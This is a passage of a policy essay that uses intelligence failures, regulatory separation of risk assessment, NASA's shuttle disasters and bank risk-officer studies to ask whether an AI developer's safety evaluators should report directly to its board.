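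In Britain, the unreliable new report that managers used to overrule Brian Jones had gone to the Prime Minister by a private route. According to Lord Butler's review, the chief of the Secret Intelligence Service briefed Tony Blair about the source on 12 September 2002, and recalled saying that the case was still developing and the source unproven. Butler thought the report might have been given more weight than an untested source would normally receive, because the government was writing its public dossier at the time. He also concluded that it was wrong to withhold the report from the defence experts who could have judged its credibility.

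The chief's briefing was stovepiping, and the treatment of Jones was filtering. A rule giving every assessor direct access to the Prime Minister would have let both accounts reach him, but Jones would have been arguing without seeing the other side's evidence. A right to see it might have helped Jones more than direct access.

### Which remedy fits which case

Several of the cases belong under more than one kind of failure.

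| Failure | Cases | Likely effect of a direct line |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Sentries and the Unit 8200 officer, 2023; the National Security Agency's analysts, 1973; Jones, 2002 | Would have delivered the warning, with no guarantee of belief |
| Evidence nobody joined | CIA and FBI, 2001; the Jericho Wall plan and the Operations Division, 2023 | Little |
| Stovepiping | The Pentagon policy office, 2002; the new British source, 2002 | Was part of the problem |
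| A warning received and disbelieved | Zamir, 1973; the general threat from al-Qaeda, 2001; the dissents on the tubes, 2002; the Israeli reviewer, 2023 | None, since the warning had already arrived |

Coordination does lose warnings, but mostly when it gives someone the power to stop them. A rule about who could publish assessments blocked the American agency's warning in 1973, and a superior's veto blocked the Israeli officer's in 2023. Comparing reports was not to blame in either case. The cases where warnings were disbelieved are a bigger problem for supporters of direct access, who assume that a decision maker will usually act on a warning once he hears it. They are just as big a problem for supporters of recorded dissent, because the dissents on the tubes were in print.

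The 1973 case is hard to classify. Israel's ministers knew about the troops on the border, but they had no second interpretation from anyone with the standing to offer one. One could call this filtering of interpretations rather than facts. An AI developer's board could be in the same position if it reads every test result but hears only the head of safety's account of what the results mean.

### Betts's argument that reorganisation cannot cure this

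The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable and that reorganisation cannot remove them. According to E-IR's summary, he thought that decision makers had most often made the most crucial mistakes, by reading intelligence through their own preconceptions. Analysts had made them only occasionally, and collectors of information seldom. Failures of communication are easier to identify after a disaster than failures of belief, so reformers change the organisation without addressing the preconceptions.

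He also thought that each remedy creates a new weakness. If analysts assume the worst every time, their readers stop reacting. If a government merges its agencies, the rivalries tend to come back inside the new body. Multiple advocacy gives more views to the decision maker, who may simply pick the one that suits his policy. In Vietnam, the agencies running the war tended to be optimistic and the CIA pessimistic, and policymakers preferred the optimists. An official devil's advocate may lend weight to a silly objection or accustom people to ignoring objections.

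Finally, reforms decay because they take time and money, and officials who get no practical benefit from them let them lapse. Israel's review department had shrunk to almost nothing when it was most needed. The United States abolished its National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 2011, on the grounds that every analyst was responsible for warning. The WMD Commission listed half a dozen earlier inquiries that had found poor coordination and a reluctance to share information.

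These cases support Betts on most points, but "inevitable" is easy to misread, because he accepted that modest reforms can make errors less likely. Suppose a country faces ten surprise attacks over a century, and a reform reduces its chance of missing each one from 30% to 20%. On average it will miss two instead of three, which could save thousands of lives. Yet the chance that it misses at least one falls only from 97% to 89%. Someone who judges the reform by whether failures still happen will conclude that it did not work.

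Betts favored a better intermediary. His ideal head of intelligence would be both a serious analyst and a skilled politician, who could explain to the president why the agencies disagreed and argue for an unusual view when it deserved a hearing. He knew that such people are rare, and that the president would also have to want to listen. His argument also implies that if some warnings will always fail, a decision maker needs a plan that works without a warning. The Agranat Commission's criticism of the army supports this. For an AI developer, such a plan might mean being able to withdraw a model quickly after release.

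### What a record of disasters leaves out

All of these cases come from inquiries into disasters, and nobody holds an inquiry into a warning that a manager rightly ignored. Suppose a service receives 1,000 alarming reports, of which ten are true, and its managers stop 90% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones. If a disaster and an inquiry follow each of the three lost warnings, every inquiry will find that a manager blocked a true report, and none will count the 891 false reports that managers also blocked. Without the managers, leaders would have had to find ten true reports among 1,000 instead of seven among 106.

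Hindsight makes the true warnings look clearer than they were. Shlaim thinks the Agranat commissioners separated signals from noise more sharply than anyone could have done at the time, partly because Egypt and Syria had worked hard to deceive Israel. Zeira's method had also succeeded only months earlier, and an inquiry into that episode alone would have praised him for keeping calm. In May 1973 the army had prepared for an attack that he considered unlikely, and no attack came.

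The remedies proposed after the 1973 war may predate the evidence for them. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, describes the attack on military intelligence's monopoly as a long-held pet project of Yigael Yadin, one of the Agranat commissioners. Yadin had helped to lead a 1963 review that recommended much the same thing. He may have been right both times, but the commission's recommendation is weaker evidence about 1973 than it seems, because the war confirmed what he already thought.

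Another weakness of the evidence on 2023 is that much of it comes from leaks, press interviews and reviews by the services themselves, and people who gave a warning have more reason to talk to journalists than people who dismissed one. As of June 2025, Israel's government had not set up an independent commission of inquiry. Even a good commission would have trouble finding out how many equally confident warnings from sentries and analysts in earlier years had turned out to be wrong. An AI developer could avoid this problem by recording, from the start, every finding that an evaluator wanted the board to see, whether the board saw it, and whether it turned out to be right.

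## Whether separating risk assessors makes regulation safer

Regulators assess risks routinely and keep records even when nothing goes wrong, so disasters dominate their history less than they do the history of intelligence services. Regulators also have to choose whether assessors share an office with the people who decide what to do about a danger, have their own office, or belong to another organisation. Separation may protect assessors from pressure, but it may also mean that they know less about the decision, answer too late or are easier to ignore.

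### Two tasks or two organisations

In the late 1970s, critics accused American regulators of deciding to ban a chemical first and exaggerating its dangers afterwards. Four federal agencies regulated chemicals that might cause cancer, and each usually made its own assessments. Two proposals would each have separated this work from the agencies and centralised it in a single body. In 1980, Representative William Wampler introduced a bill for a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists, who would settle disputed scientific questions within 90 days and whose answers would bind the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, wanted 15 part-time scientists whose findings an agency could rebut.

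Congress asked for a study of these ideas, and a National Research Council committee produced *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates the harm a substance may do, from risk management, which weighs that harm against costs, law and politics to choose a response. It wanted every agency to keep the two tasks distinct, but it rejected an outside assessment body and recommended no particular structure inside the agencies.

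An agency can separate risk assessment from rule-making while the people who do them still work side by side. A toxicologist can write down her estimate of a solvent's dangers, with her assumptions, before anyone discusses the cost of replacing it. Outside scientists can check her work, even if she sits next door to the colleague who drafts the rule. Moving her to another department would not achieve the same thing if she never wrote her assumptions down.

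The committee's main argument was that risk assessment always involves policy choices as well as science. Two formulas may fit the results in mice equally well, yet one predicts 30 cancers among workers at the doses they breathe and the other predicts none. A toxicologist who picks the first because she would rather be cautious has made a policy choice. She would make the same choice at an independent council, which would then have to answer for it politically. Uniform guidelines at least make such choices visible by stating what assessors should assume when the evidence doesn't settle the question.

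The committee also looked at separation in practice. Its survey, in the National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, includes two bodies that Congress created in 1970. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) studied workplace hazards and recommended standards, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in a different government department, set them. By May 1982, NIOSH had sent OSHA documents on more than 90 subjects. OSHA had issued permanent health standards for only 23 substances or processes in ten years, 14 of them in a single rule. Until 1976, NIOSH staff had chosen their subjects with little or no input from OSHA, so their work often addressed questions OSHA hadn't asked. OSHA eventually built up its own health staff and did the assessments itself, partly because of the separation and partly because a court had told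 it to review the studies itself.

The same problem arose, less severely, at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where risk assessors were less separate from regulators. The EPA's Carcinogen Assessment Group was in its research office, away from the daily pressures on the offices that wrote the rules. The group assessed about 150 chemicals in six years, but the office responsible for toxic substances did its own assessments, apparently in part because the group took too long. Decision makers at an AI developer may likewise stop relying on an evaluator who needs a month if the developer's own team can answer in a week.

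The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once tried something close to a scientific court, in which a board of three independent scientists heard the dispute over the sweetener aspartame. The parties argued at length about who should sit on the board, and the process took more than a year. The board advised against approval, but the commissioner rejected its advice.

Keeping risk assessors and decision makers together also led to failures. In 1979, the FDA announced that it was considering action against nitrite, a food preservative, before its food scientists had evaluated the critical data. As a procedural remedy for such cases, the committee asked agencies in the National Academies' *Recommendations* to complete a detailed written assessment before deciding whether to regulate. An independent panel would review the assessment before the agency announced anything, since officials resist criticism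 of a position they have already taken in public. The panel could not bind the agency, but it would publish its criticisms, and the agency would have to discuss the important ones. The panel could also review decisions not to regulate, which an agency might otherwise never submit.

Reviewers' objections can be misunderstood if they aren't written down. One EPA panel criticised six pairs of draft assessments in a public meeting but never wrote a report, and people were later confused about what it had objected to.

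### One assessment, four decisions

The committee preferred occasional joint assessments to a permanent central body. One example was a panel on formaldehyde, a chemical used in insulation, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission requested in April 1980. Sixteen government scientists, some from the other three regulators, met three times and finished in six or seven months. They concluded that inhaled formaldehyde causes cancer in animals and that no study of people ruled out a risk to humans.

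The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned one kind of formaldehyde insulation in 1982. The EPA declined to act, OSHA refused to issue an emergency standard, and the FDA judged that exposure from the products it regulated was very low. The agencies had different laws and regulated different exposures, and a presidential election had changed the policies of two of them, so their different decisions were not necessarily the failure that supporters of a central assessor might see. The agencies started from a shared assessment that each was free to dissent from, but it did not make them agree about how much risk to accept.

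The committee largely admitted the limits of its evidence. It had little data and no accepted way to score agencies, so it relied heavily on its members' experience. It found no clear evidence that political or economic considerations influenced assessments less where the separation was greater. But it examined fewer than a dozen arrangements, which differed in many other ways, so it could have missed even a fairly large benefit from separation. The FDA, which would have lost work to an outside body, also paid for the study, though Congress had ordered it. The evidence for the drawbacks of separation is somewhat better, because NIOSH's unused documents are on the record.

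### The FDA after Vioxx

Many of a new drug's dangers appear only after approval. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including such a death. The FDA therefore had one office that approved drugs and another that monitored them afterwards, and in 2004 the relationship between the two offices became a public scandal.

That September, Merck withdrew its anti-inflammatory drug Vioxx because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Critics told Congress that the FDA had been slow to act on evidence it had held since 2001. David Graham, a senior scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, testified at the Senate hearing that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness*. He argued that the officials who approved a drug had a conflict of interest when they later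 had to decide whether it was dangerous.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, then examined how the two offices worked together. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), the Office of New Drugs had 715 staff and made the decisions, including whether to change a label or seek a drug's withdrawal. The Office of Drug Safety had 106 staff and only gave advice. It did not always learn what the larger office had done with that advice, and its own managers kept no systematic record of what their staff had recommended. The Office of New Drugs also organised the meetings where outside experts discussed particular drugs, and sometimes excluded safety staff from them. Eight people had directed the safety office and its predecessors in ten years.

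The FDA had procedures for resolving disputes between offices and for hearing individual dissenters, but nobody had used them. GAO suggested that they might not look independent enough. There were also reports that supervisors had discouraged some scientists from raising safety questions, so the lack of use may not mean that staff agreed. GAO studied four drugs in depth, none of them Vioxx, and warned against generalising from them.

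Being separate was part of the problem for these safety assessors. They already had their own office and director, but no decision required their agreement, so their colleagues could leave them out.

Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed separating them further by creating a new centre inside the FDA for drugs already on sale. It would have had its own power to act and a director who reported to the commissioner. This would have answered Graham's objection. Besides its reputation, the Office of New Drugs had approval deadlines to meet and funding to protect, since fees from drug companies supplied more than half of its budget.

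Opponents of a separate centre argued that nobody can judge a drug by its harms alone. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000 and saves 20. Officials responsible only for safety would get the blame for the death and no credit for the 20 lives, so they might withdraw drugs that they should keep on the market. A new centre would also have had to repeat much of the work of the Office of New Drugs or ask it for help. That office had read the original trials, and by the FDA's count its scientific and technical staff spent 51% of their effort on safety.

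The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, the medical arm of the National Academies, to review the whole system. Its 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, rejected creating a new body. Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, reports that the panel blamed "interoffice polarization" for marginalizing safety staff and wanted to integrate the two offices more closely. According to a National Academies summary, the central recommendation was that a member of the safety office join the team reviewing each new drug application, and that the two offices have "joint authority" over safety actions after approval.

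Joint authority makes it hard to exclude anyone, but it can lead to deadlock if one office wants a warning on the label and the other refuses. A superior then has to decide, and should hear from both sides. The Institute's plan would in effect have sent every serious disagreement to a superior automatically, without requiring a scientist to complain about her colleagues.

The FDA had already set up a Drug Safety Oversight Board to consider important cases. After the report, it planned to give the safety office a clear role in approvals, label changes and requests for further studies, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. This would be weaker than joint authority, because colleagues could consult the office and then overrule it. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA new powers over drug safety and authorised more money for it, as HHS, the FDA's parent department, later reported. GAO told Congress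 that year that the FDA needed to do more, in testimony titled *Drug Safety: Further Actions Needed to Improve FDA's Postmarket Decision-making Process*.

It is hard to tell whether the new relation between the offices made patients safer, because the powers and money arrived at about the same time and a fall in harm could not be credited to any one of these changes. There was also no clear baseline. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) states that the committee did not try to establish whether a drug safety crisis existed.

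Funding may have mattered more than organisational structure. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) records that the safety office had $1.6 million for outside research contracts in 2006, too little to complete one high-priority study of whether drugs for attention deficit disorder harmed the heart. A comparable government programme for vaccines had received $13 million two years earlier.

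### NASA before Challenger and Columbia

NASA's engineers had evidence of danger before both space shuttle disasters, but it did not reach the people with authority over the flights in a form that led them to act.

On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice during a conference call. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, then overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next day, killing all seven people on board.

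The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry, found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known. It also noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call. The commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator, and NASA created one that year.

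NASA therefore had a direct line for safety when foam from Columbia's fuel tank struck its wing in January 2003. Engineers studying the strike wanted photographs of the shuttle in orbit but did not request them through the formal channel, and mission managers called off the effort to get them. Columbia broke up on re-entry, and its crew of seven also died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The engineers could not do so without the photographs. Their analysis also reached managers in a crowded slide presentation. The engineers noted near the bottom of one slide, under a reassuring title, that the piece of foam was far outside the range of earlier tests (it was about 640 times the volume of the test pieces). Downs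 described this kind of honest compression, but here the engineers did some of it themselves.

Safety staff attended the meetings but did not challenge the conclusions. The board said this was partly because the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it. The head of safety could speak to the Administrator, but he could pass on only what his staff in the programme had been willing and able to find out.

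The board called for an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This went well beyond direct access, because the programme's managers would have to persuade the authority's engineers instead of the other way round.

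NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, outside the chain of command that runs each programme. It also has a formal route for dissent. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can accept it, accept it with her disagreement on record, or ask for a higher review. For a review, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They take it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. In an emergency, they can present the case orally and write it up later. If the engineer is still dissatisfied after the review, she can appeal as far as the Administrator.

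This is close to the joint assessment with a dissent channel described earlier, and it avoids stovepiping because the Administrator never hears one side alone. However, the assessor has to appeal through her own superiors and may lose some goodwill each time.

A launch decision in 2006 tested the new culture. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery on its second flight after the disaster until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch anyway. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that does not show that Griffin was right, because a safe return would have been by far the most likely result even if the chance of disaster had been one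 in 20. The direct route to the administrator did work as intended, since Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why when he made the decision.

### What separation cost

The bodies paid for separation in different ways, partly because they had separated different things.

| Assessors | Knowledge | Speed | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIOSH, in another department | Chose subjects with little guidance from the regulator | Ran to a different timetable | Few documents led to standards |
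| EPA's cancer group, in another office | Little loss, since staff met the rule writers | Apparently too slow for one office | That office did its own assessments |
| FDA's safety office before 2007 | Did not always learn what became of its advice | Went back and forth with the deciding office | Could only advise |
| NASA's safety staff before 2003 | Only loosely involved in the study of the foam | No clear delay | Attended meetings but rarely challenged anyone |

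The case for blaming the reporting structure is strongest for Challenger. The engineers had reached the right conclusion, identifiable managers failed to pass it on, and the commission that investigated the accident thought the officials above those managers would have acted on it. Direct access to those officials for Thiokol's engineers would probably have prevented that launch. It might not have prevented a later disaster, since NASA had been flying with seals it knew to be faulty.

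Organizational structure explains less about the loss of Columbia. The managers knew about the foam strike and believed it was harmless, just as Israel's ministers had known about the troops on the border. An independent authority could have insisted on photographs of the shuttle, but the accident investigation board judged that a rescue would still have been difficult, though possible.

The FDA's organizational structure explains why its safety staff missed meetings and lost track of their own recommendations. It does not clearly explain the harm from Vioxx, because the FDA also lacked good data and the power to require some of the studies that would have provided it. The assessors' organizational position had even less to do with the four different decisions on formaldehyde.

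NASA's safety staff worked close to the shuttle programme but depended on it for funding, while NIOSH had its own budget but worked too far from OSHA to be useful. An AI developer could avoid both problems by keeping its safety testers beside the engineers who train the models and having the board safety committee set the testers' budget, pay and promotions.

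## Whether a direct line to the board changes results in companies

Many companies already let some risk assessors report to the board. Researchers could use the financial crisis of 2007–08 to test whether this helps, because it hit hundreds of American banks at about the same time. At a few of these banks the chief risk officer reported to the board, at a few others to the chief executive, and most had neither arrangement. If a direct line to the board makes a company safer, the banks that had one should have lost less.

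### The risk officer and the auditor

A chief risk officer measures a bank's risks across all its businesses, such as borrowers failing to repay, and warns when they are getting too large. If the mortgage department and the trading desk have both bet on house prices, she should be the one who adds the two bets together, which makes her a coordinator as well as an assessor. An internal auditor checks whether the company's controls work, including the risk officer's. He might pull 50 loan files and find that nobody had verified the borrower's income in 12 of them.

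Both jobs often come with two reporting lines. The functional line goes to the board or one of its committees, which approves the assessor's plan and budget, hears the findings and decides on hiring and dismissal. The administrative line goes to the chief executive, who handles everyday matters such as expenses and office space. The split is convenient because directors meet only a few times a year, but it leaves the chief executive with some influence. If the audit committee approves a plan that needs ten auditors and the chief executive is slow to fill three vacancies, part of the plan won't get done, even though nobody has overruled the committee.

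The Global Internal Audit Standards, which the IIA published in 2024, require the chief auditor to report directly to the board. The board must authorise the auditor's appointment and removal and give the auditor opportunities to speak to it without senior management present. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, issued similar principles for risk officers in 2015. Under these principles, a bank's risk officer should have direct access to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet directors without executives present. The board should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal, and the bank should publicly announce any removal.

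### Banks in the 2007–08 crisis

Before the financial crisis, few banks gave their risk officer a direct line to the board. Most had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer, according to Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They collected data on 372 American banks and could establish the reporting line for 85, mostly larger ones. At the end of 2006, the risk officer reported to the board in seven of these 85 banks and to the chief executive in six.

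On average, $100 of shares in the 85 banks in July 2007 was worth $74 by the end of 2008. Aebi and colleagues compared both small groups with the remaining 72 banks, allowing for differences in size, capital, type of business and several other things. The same $100 ended up worth about $24 more in banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about $28 less in those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Profits over the two years, as a share of the banks' equity in 2006, were 9.5 percentage points higher with a line to the board and 16.6 points lower with a line to the chief executive.

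These effects are large, but they come from 13 banks. Given the margins of error, the true advantage of reporting to the board could be anywhere from $7 to $41, and the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive anywhere from almost nothing to $55. One unlucky bank could also change the result substantially. If a local property crash, for example, had made one of the seven do 70 points worse, the group's average would have been 10 points lower.

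A more serious problem is that better-run banks may choose stronger controls. Suppose that cautious banks lose 20% in a crisis and bold ones lose 50%, and that the reporting line makes no difference. If six of the seven banks with a line to the board are cautious, but only one of the six with a line to the chief executive is, the first group loses 24% on average and the second loses 45%. A researcher would find a gap of 21 points and might attribute all of it to the reporting line.

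Aebi and colleagues could rule out some versions of this problem. They used reporting lines from before the crisis, so a bank's losses can't have caused it to change them. They also adjusted for how far each bank's shares fell in the 1998 crisis, because banks that did badly then tended to do badly again ten years later. Among the 75 banks old enough to include, the gaps were slightly larger after this adjustment. But one earlier crisis may not fully show how cautious a bank is, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no valid statistical method for separating the effect of the reporting line from the effects of other things that might go with it.

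Some of their other results make it less obvious that boards were the reason. Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. In the full sample, banks with more independent directors, or more directors who had worked in finance, did somewhat worse, although neither pattern was clear among the 85. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis, boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked. If so, a risk officer reporting directly to such a board would have been warning the people who wanted the risk.

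How often directors met may also have mattered. Among the 85 banks, having a risk committee was associated with a return 31 points lower, but each meeting a year was associated with a return about 5 points higher. By these estimates, a bank with a committee did as well as a bank without one only if the committee met six or seven times a year, and the average was about four. Riskier banks may have been more likely to set up a committee, so the result doesn't show that a bank should abolish one that seldom meets. It does suggest that a company shouldn't get much credit for having a committee until someone has checked how often it meets.

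### The strength of risk management

A larger dataset covers how much power risk officers had, but not whom they reported to. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank every year on six facts. Four were about the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether she was an executive, whether she was among its five best-paid people, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

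Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk mainly by the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. This fall averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. For a bank that scored one standard deviation higher, roughly enough to move an average bank into the top sixth, the expected fall was 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself in other years, the figure was 4.1%.

The differences were greater during the crisis. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 11% smaller falls on the worst days, a 42% better annual share return and an 89% better return on assets. The last figure is so large partly because average profits in those years were small, and Ellul and Yerramilli urge great caution about all three. Banks with higher scores also seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference mostly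 disappeared once the researchers allowed for the very biggest banks owning disproportionately many. In normal years, a higher score was not associated with better share returns.

Ellul and Yerramilli worried that cautious banks might choose strong controls, and found evidence that they do. Banks whose shares suffered most in 1998 had weaker controls than other banks for years afterwards and didn't strengthen them any faster. A bank that fitted its controls to its risks would presumably have strengthened them after a scare like that. It seems more likely that some banks had a bold culture and kept it.

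Ellul and Yerramilli tried to get around this by predicting each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own taste for risk should have little to do with what its peers did. Banks with higher predicted scores were also safer, so the controls themselves probably helped. The method isn't conclusive, because in 1999 Congress loosened the rules on what banks could do, which may have changed both the controls and the risks of banks of a certain size. The researchers think that strong controls reduce risk and that cautious banks choose strong controls, but that it is very hard to say how much each contributes. This seems right, and their study is better evidence than the comparison of 13 banks, though it doesn't directly test reporting lines.

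The researchers also examined the two halves of the score separately. In the crisis, smaller falls on the worst days, fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with a more experienced and more active risk committee. Better return on assets was associated mainly with a better-paid risk officer. When the researchers compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither half alone was clearly related to falls on the worst days. These results could mean that a strong assessor and an attentive committee each need the other, or that the study was too small to tell the halves apart.

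The finding about experienced directors seems to conflict with that of Aebi and colleagues, who found that banks with more directors from finance did worse. But Aebi and colleagues counted the whole board, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked only at independent members of the risk committee. Perhaps a former banker asks better questions when her job is to watch for danger than when it is to help the bank grow, though neither study tested this.

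Both studies are also hard to apply to AI evaluators, because a bank's risk officer is a coordinator. If the seven banks did benefit from giving that officer a direct line, the reason may be that a coordinator independent of the chief executive gave the directors the whole picture. An AI developer would copy that by having its head of safety report to the board safety committee. The results are much weaker evidence for giving a direct line to an outside evaluator who knows about one fault.

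### An empty post at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which held more than $200 billion in assets at its peak, failed in March 2023. The failure cost the American deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's review quoted by beSpacific, a blog on law and technology. The bank owned many long-term bonds, which fell in value as interest rates rose, and most of its depositors had more money in their accounts than the insurance covered. When they became nervous, they all tried to withdraw their money at once.

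Federal rules require the risk officer of a large bank to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Silicon Valley Bank had nobody in that job for about eight months of 2022, while interest rates were rising quickly. Its risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stopped performing the role in April and left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). Olson had been in the job for about three months when the bank collapsed.

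That April, the bank hired a consultant whose report deemed its deposits safer than before, as Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* recounts. A report like that can make a bank look safer without changing anything it owns. If the bank assumes depositors will leave their money in place for six years instead of three, it can expect to keep funding its old, low-yielding bonds with cheap deposits, so a rise in interest rates appears to hurt it less. A risk officer's job would have been to ask how the consultant knew that depositors would stay, and to tell the directors if the answer was poor.

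But the bank had bought most of its long-term bonds before April 2022, when it still had a risk officer, so the empty post doesn't fully explain the failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that senior managers had failed to manage basic risks and that the board had failed to oversee them or hold them accountable. The San Francisco Standard (2023) reported that executives' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, and included no incentives tied to managing risk. Directors who approved such pay and left the risk officer's post empty for eight months may not have done much with her warnings.

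Even an assessor with the power to compel action may not get a problem fixed. The bank's supervisors warned it and could order it to change, which a risk officer can't do, but the Federal Reserve found that they didn't do enough to make sure the bank fixed the weaknesses they identified. They had also been slow to see how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew.

A board can at least keep receiving information while the risk officer's post is vacant. It could name a deputy who takes over the officer's right of access on the day she stops work, and require the chief executive to explain any vacancy that lasts more than a month. The same would apply to an AI developer whose head of safety resigns shortly before a release.

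### When auditors tell the board less

The studies of banks compare company outcomes, so they can't show whether assessors were honest with their boards. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) tested this directly in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, an experiment in which 172 experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. The experiment varied the level of risk and whether the auditors reported to the audit committee or to management. Auditors gave lower ratings when they reported to the committee.

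Norman and colleagues attribute this to the auditors feeling more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk to the committee. The profession expects the opposite, and its standards treat a line to the board as a protection. But the committee also controls auditors' budgets and jobs, and it may respond to a high rating by asking why they didn't find the problem last year. A high rating may also get colleagues they have to keep working with into serious trouble. Norman and colleagues conclude that the committee can itself threaten auditors' independence.

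They also tried breaking the assessment into parts as a possible remedy. Instead of giving one overall rating, an auditor might separately judge whether managers have a motive for fraud, have the opportunity, and seem willing. The technique had worked differently with external auditors, and it did not bring the expected benefits here. Giving assessors a more detailed form may therefore not get a board franker answers.

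The experiment is good evidence on cause and effect because the researchers, not the companies, chose the reporting line. Its weakness is that the auditors were responding to an exercise. An auditor at a real company may know that his committee's chair is fair-minded, or that the finance director retaliates, and either could matter more than the formal line. A lower rating also isn't necessarily a worse one, since an auditor who reports to management might exaggerate to get attention.

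Other research gives only limited help. *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam, 2009) studied Australian internal auditors and found that a strong relationship with the audit committee did not seem to change their willingness to report a breakdown in risk procedures. That is less worrying than the result of the American experiment, but it doesn't show the benefit that supporters of direct access would predict. A doctoral study published by the IIA compared career auditors with people working in internal audit on their way to a job in management. It found no significant difference between the two groups, although the future managers might be expected to be softer on management. It also found no sign that reporting to the audit committee's chair rather than the chief financial officer mattered more for one group than the other.

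Fraud may be unusually hard to report. A high rating comes close to accusing a colleague of a crime, while an evaluator who finds that a model helps with cyberattacks isn't accusing anyone. Outside evaluators also don't share an office with the people their findings embarrass. A developer's own evaluators are more like the auditors in the experiment, because they have to keep working with the team that built the model and the directors may control their budget.

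### Candour, delivery and action

A direct line makes a finding more likely to reach the board, but can still leave the board worse informed if the assessor softens the finding enough. Suppose an auditor privately puts the risk of fraud at 60%. He would write 60% in a report to management, which has a 64% chance of passing it on. He would write only 50% in a report to the audit committee, which would certainly receive it. If the committee investigates any risk above 45%, the direct line is better, because it always leads to an investigation, while reporting through management does so 64% of the time. If the committee investigates only risks above 55%, the direct line is worse, because it never leads to an investigation, while reporting through management still does so 64% of the time.

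The numbers are invented, and managers might soften the rating as well as sometimes withholding it. A committee that knew its auditors rounded their ratings down could also lower its threshold, but it would need to know roughly how much they rounded down. It would do better to ask for the evidence behind the rating.

Norman and colleagues therefore measured the direct line's effect on what assessors say, which got worse in their experiment. The differences between banks concern what companies did, because a bank avoids losses only if somebody sells the risky assets or refuses to buy them. The better results at banks with active risk committees and the board's failure at Silicon Valley Bank also suggest that results depend on whether somebody acts. None of this research followed a warning from the assessor to the directors' decision, so it can't show that the seven banks did better because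 their boards heard more.

The two effects need different remedies. If assessors are toning down their findings, the board can protect their jobs and be careful how it treats the next person who brings bad news. If the findings arrive intact and the directors do nothing, the company needs a committee that meets more often and includes people who understand the subject, and executive pay that doesn't reward ignoring the risks.

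## Whether independence survives a decision maker who dislikes the findings

A board that gives an assessor direct access can usually take it away. Suppose the chair of the board safety committee invites an evaluator to every quarterly meeting but is free to stop. The head of safety can no longer edit the evaluator's findings, but she now depends on the chair for access, and he may dislike being told at every meeting that the company should delay a release. An evaluator who reports through the head of safety has less reason to care whether the chair likes her, because she never meets him.

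She could give in to this pressure without writing anything false. Suppose each unwelcome finding carries a 20% risk that the chair stops inviting her. After three such findings, the chance that she is still invited is 0.8³, or 51%. If she expects to find something much worse next year, she might reasonably keep quiet about a moderate fault now, and the board would take her silence as good news. A rule that she must report every fault above a stated severity would help, because the chair could not blame her for choosing to report it.

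### Kent and Gates on distance

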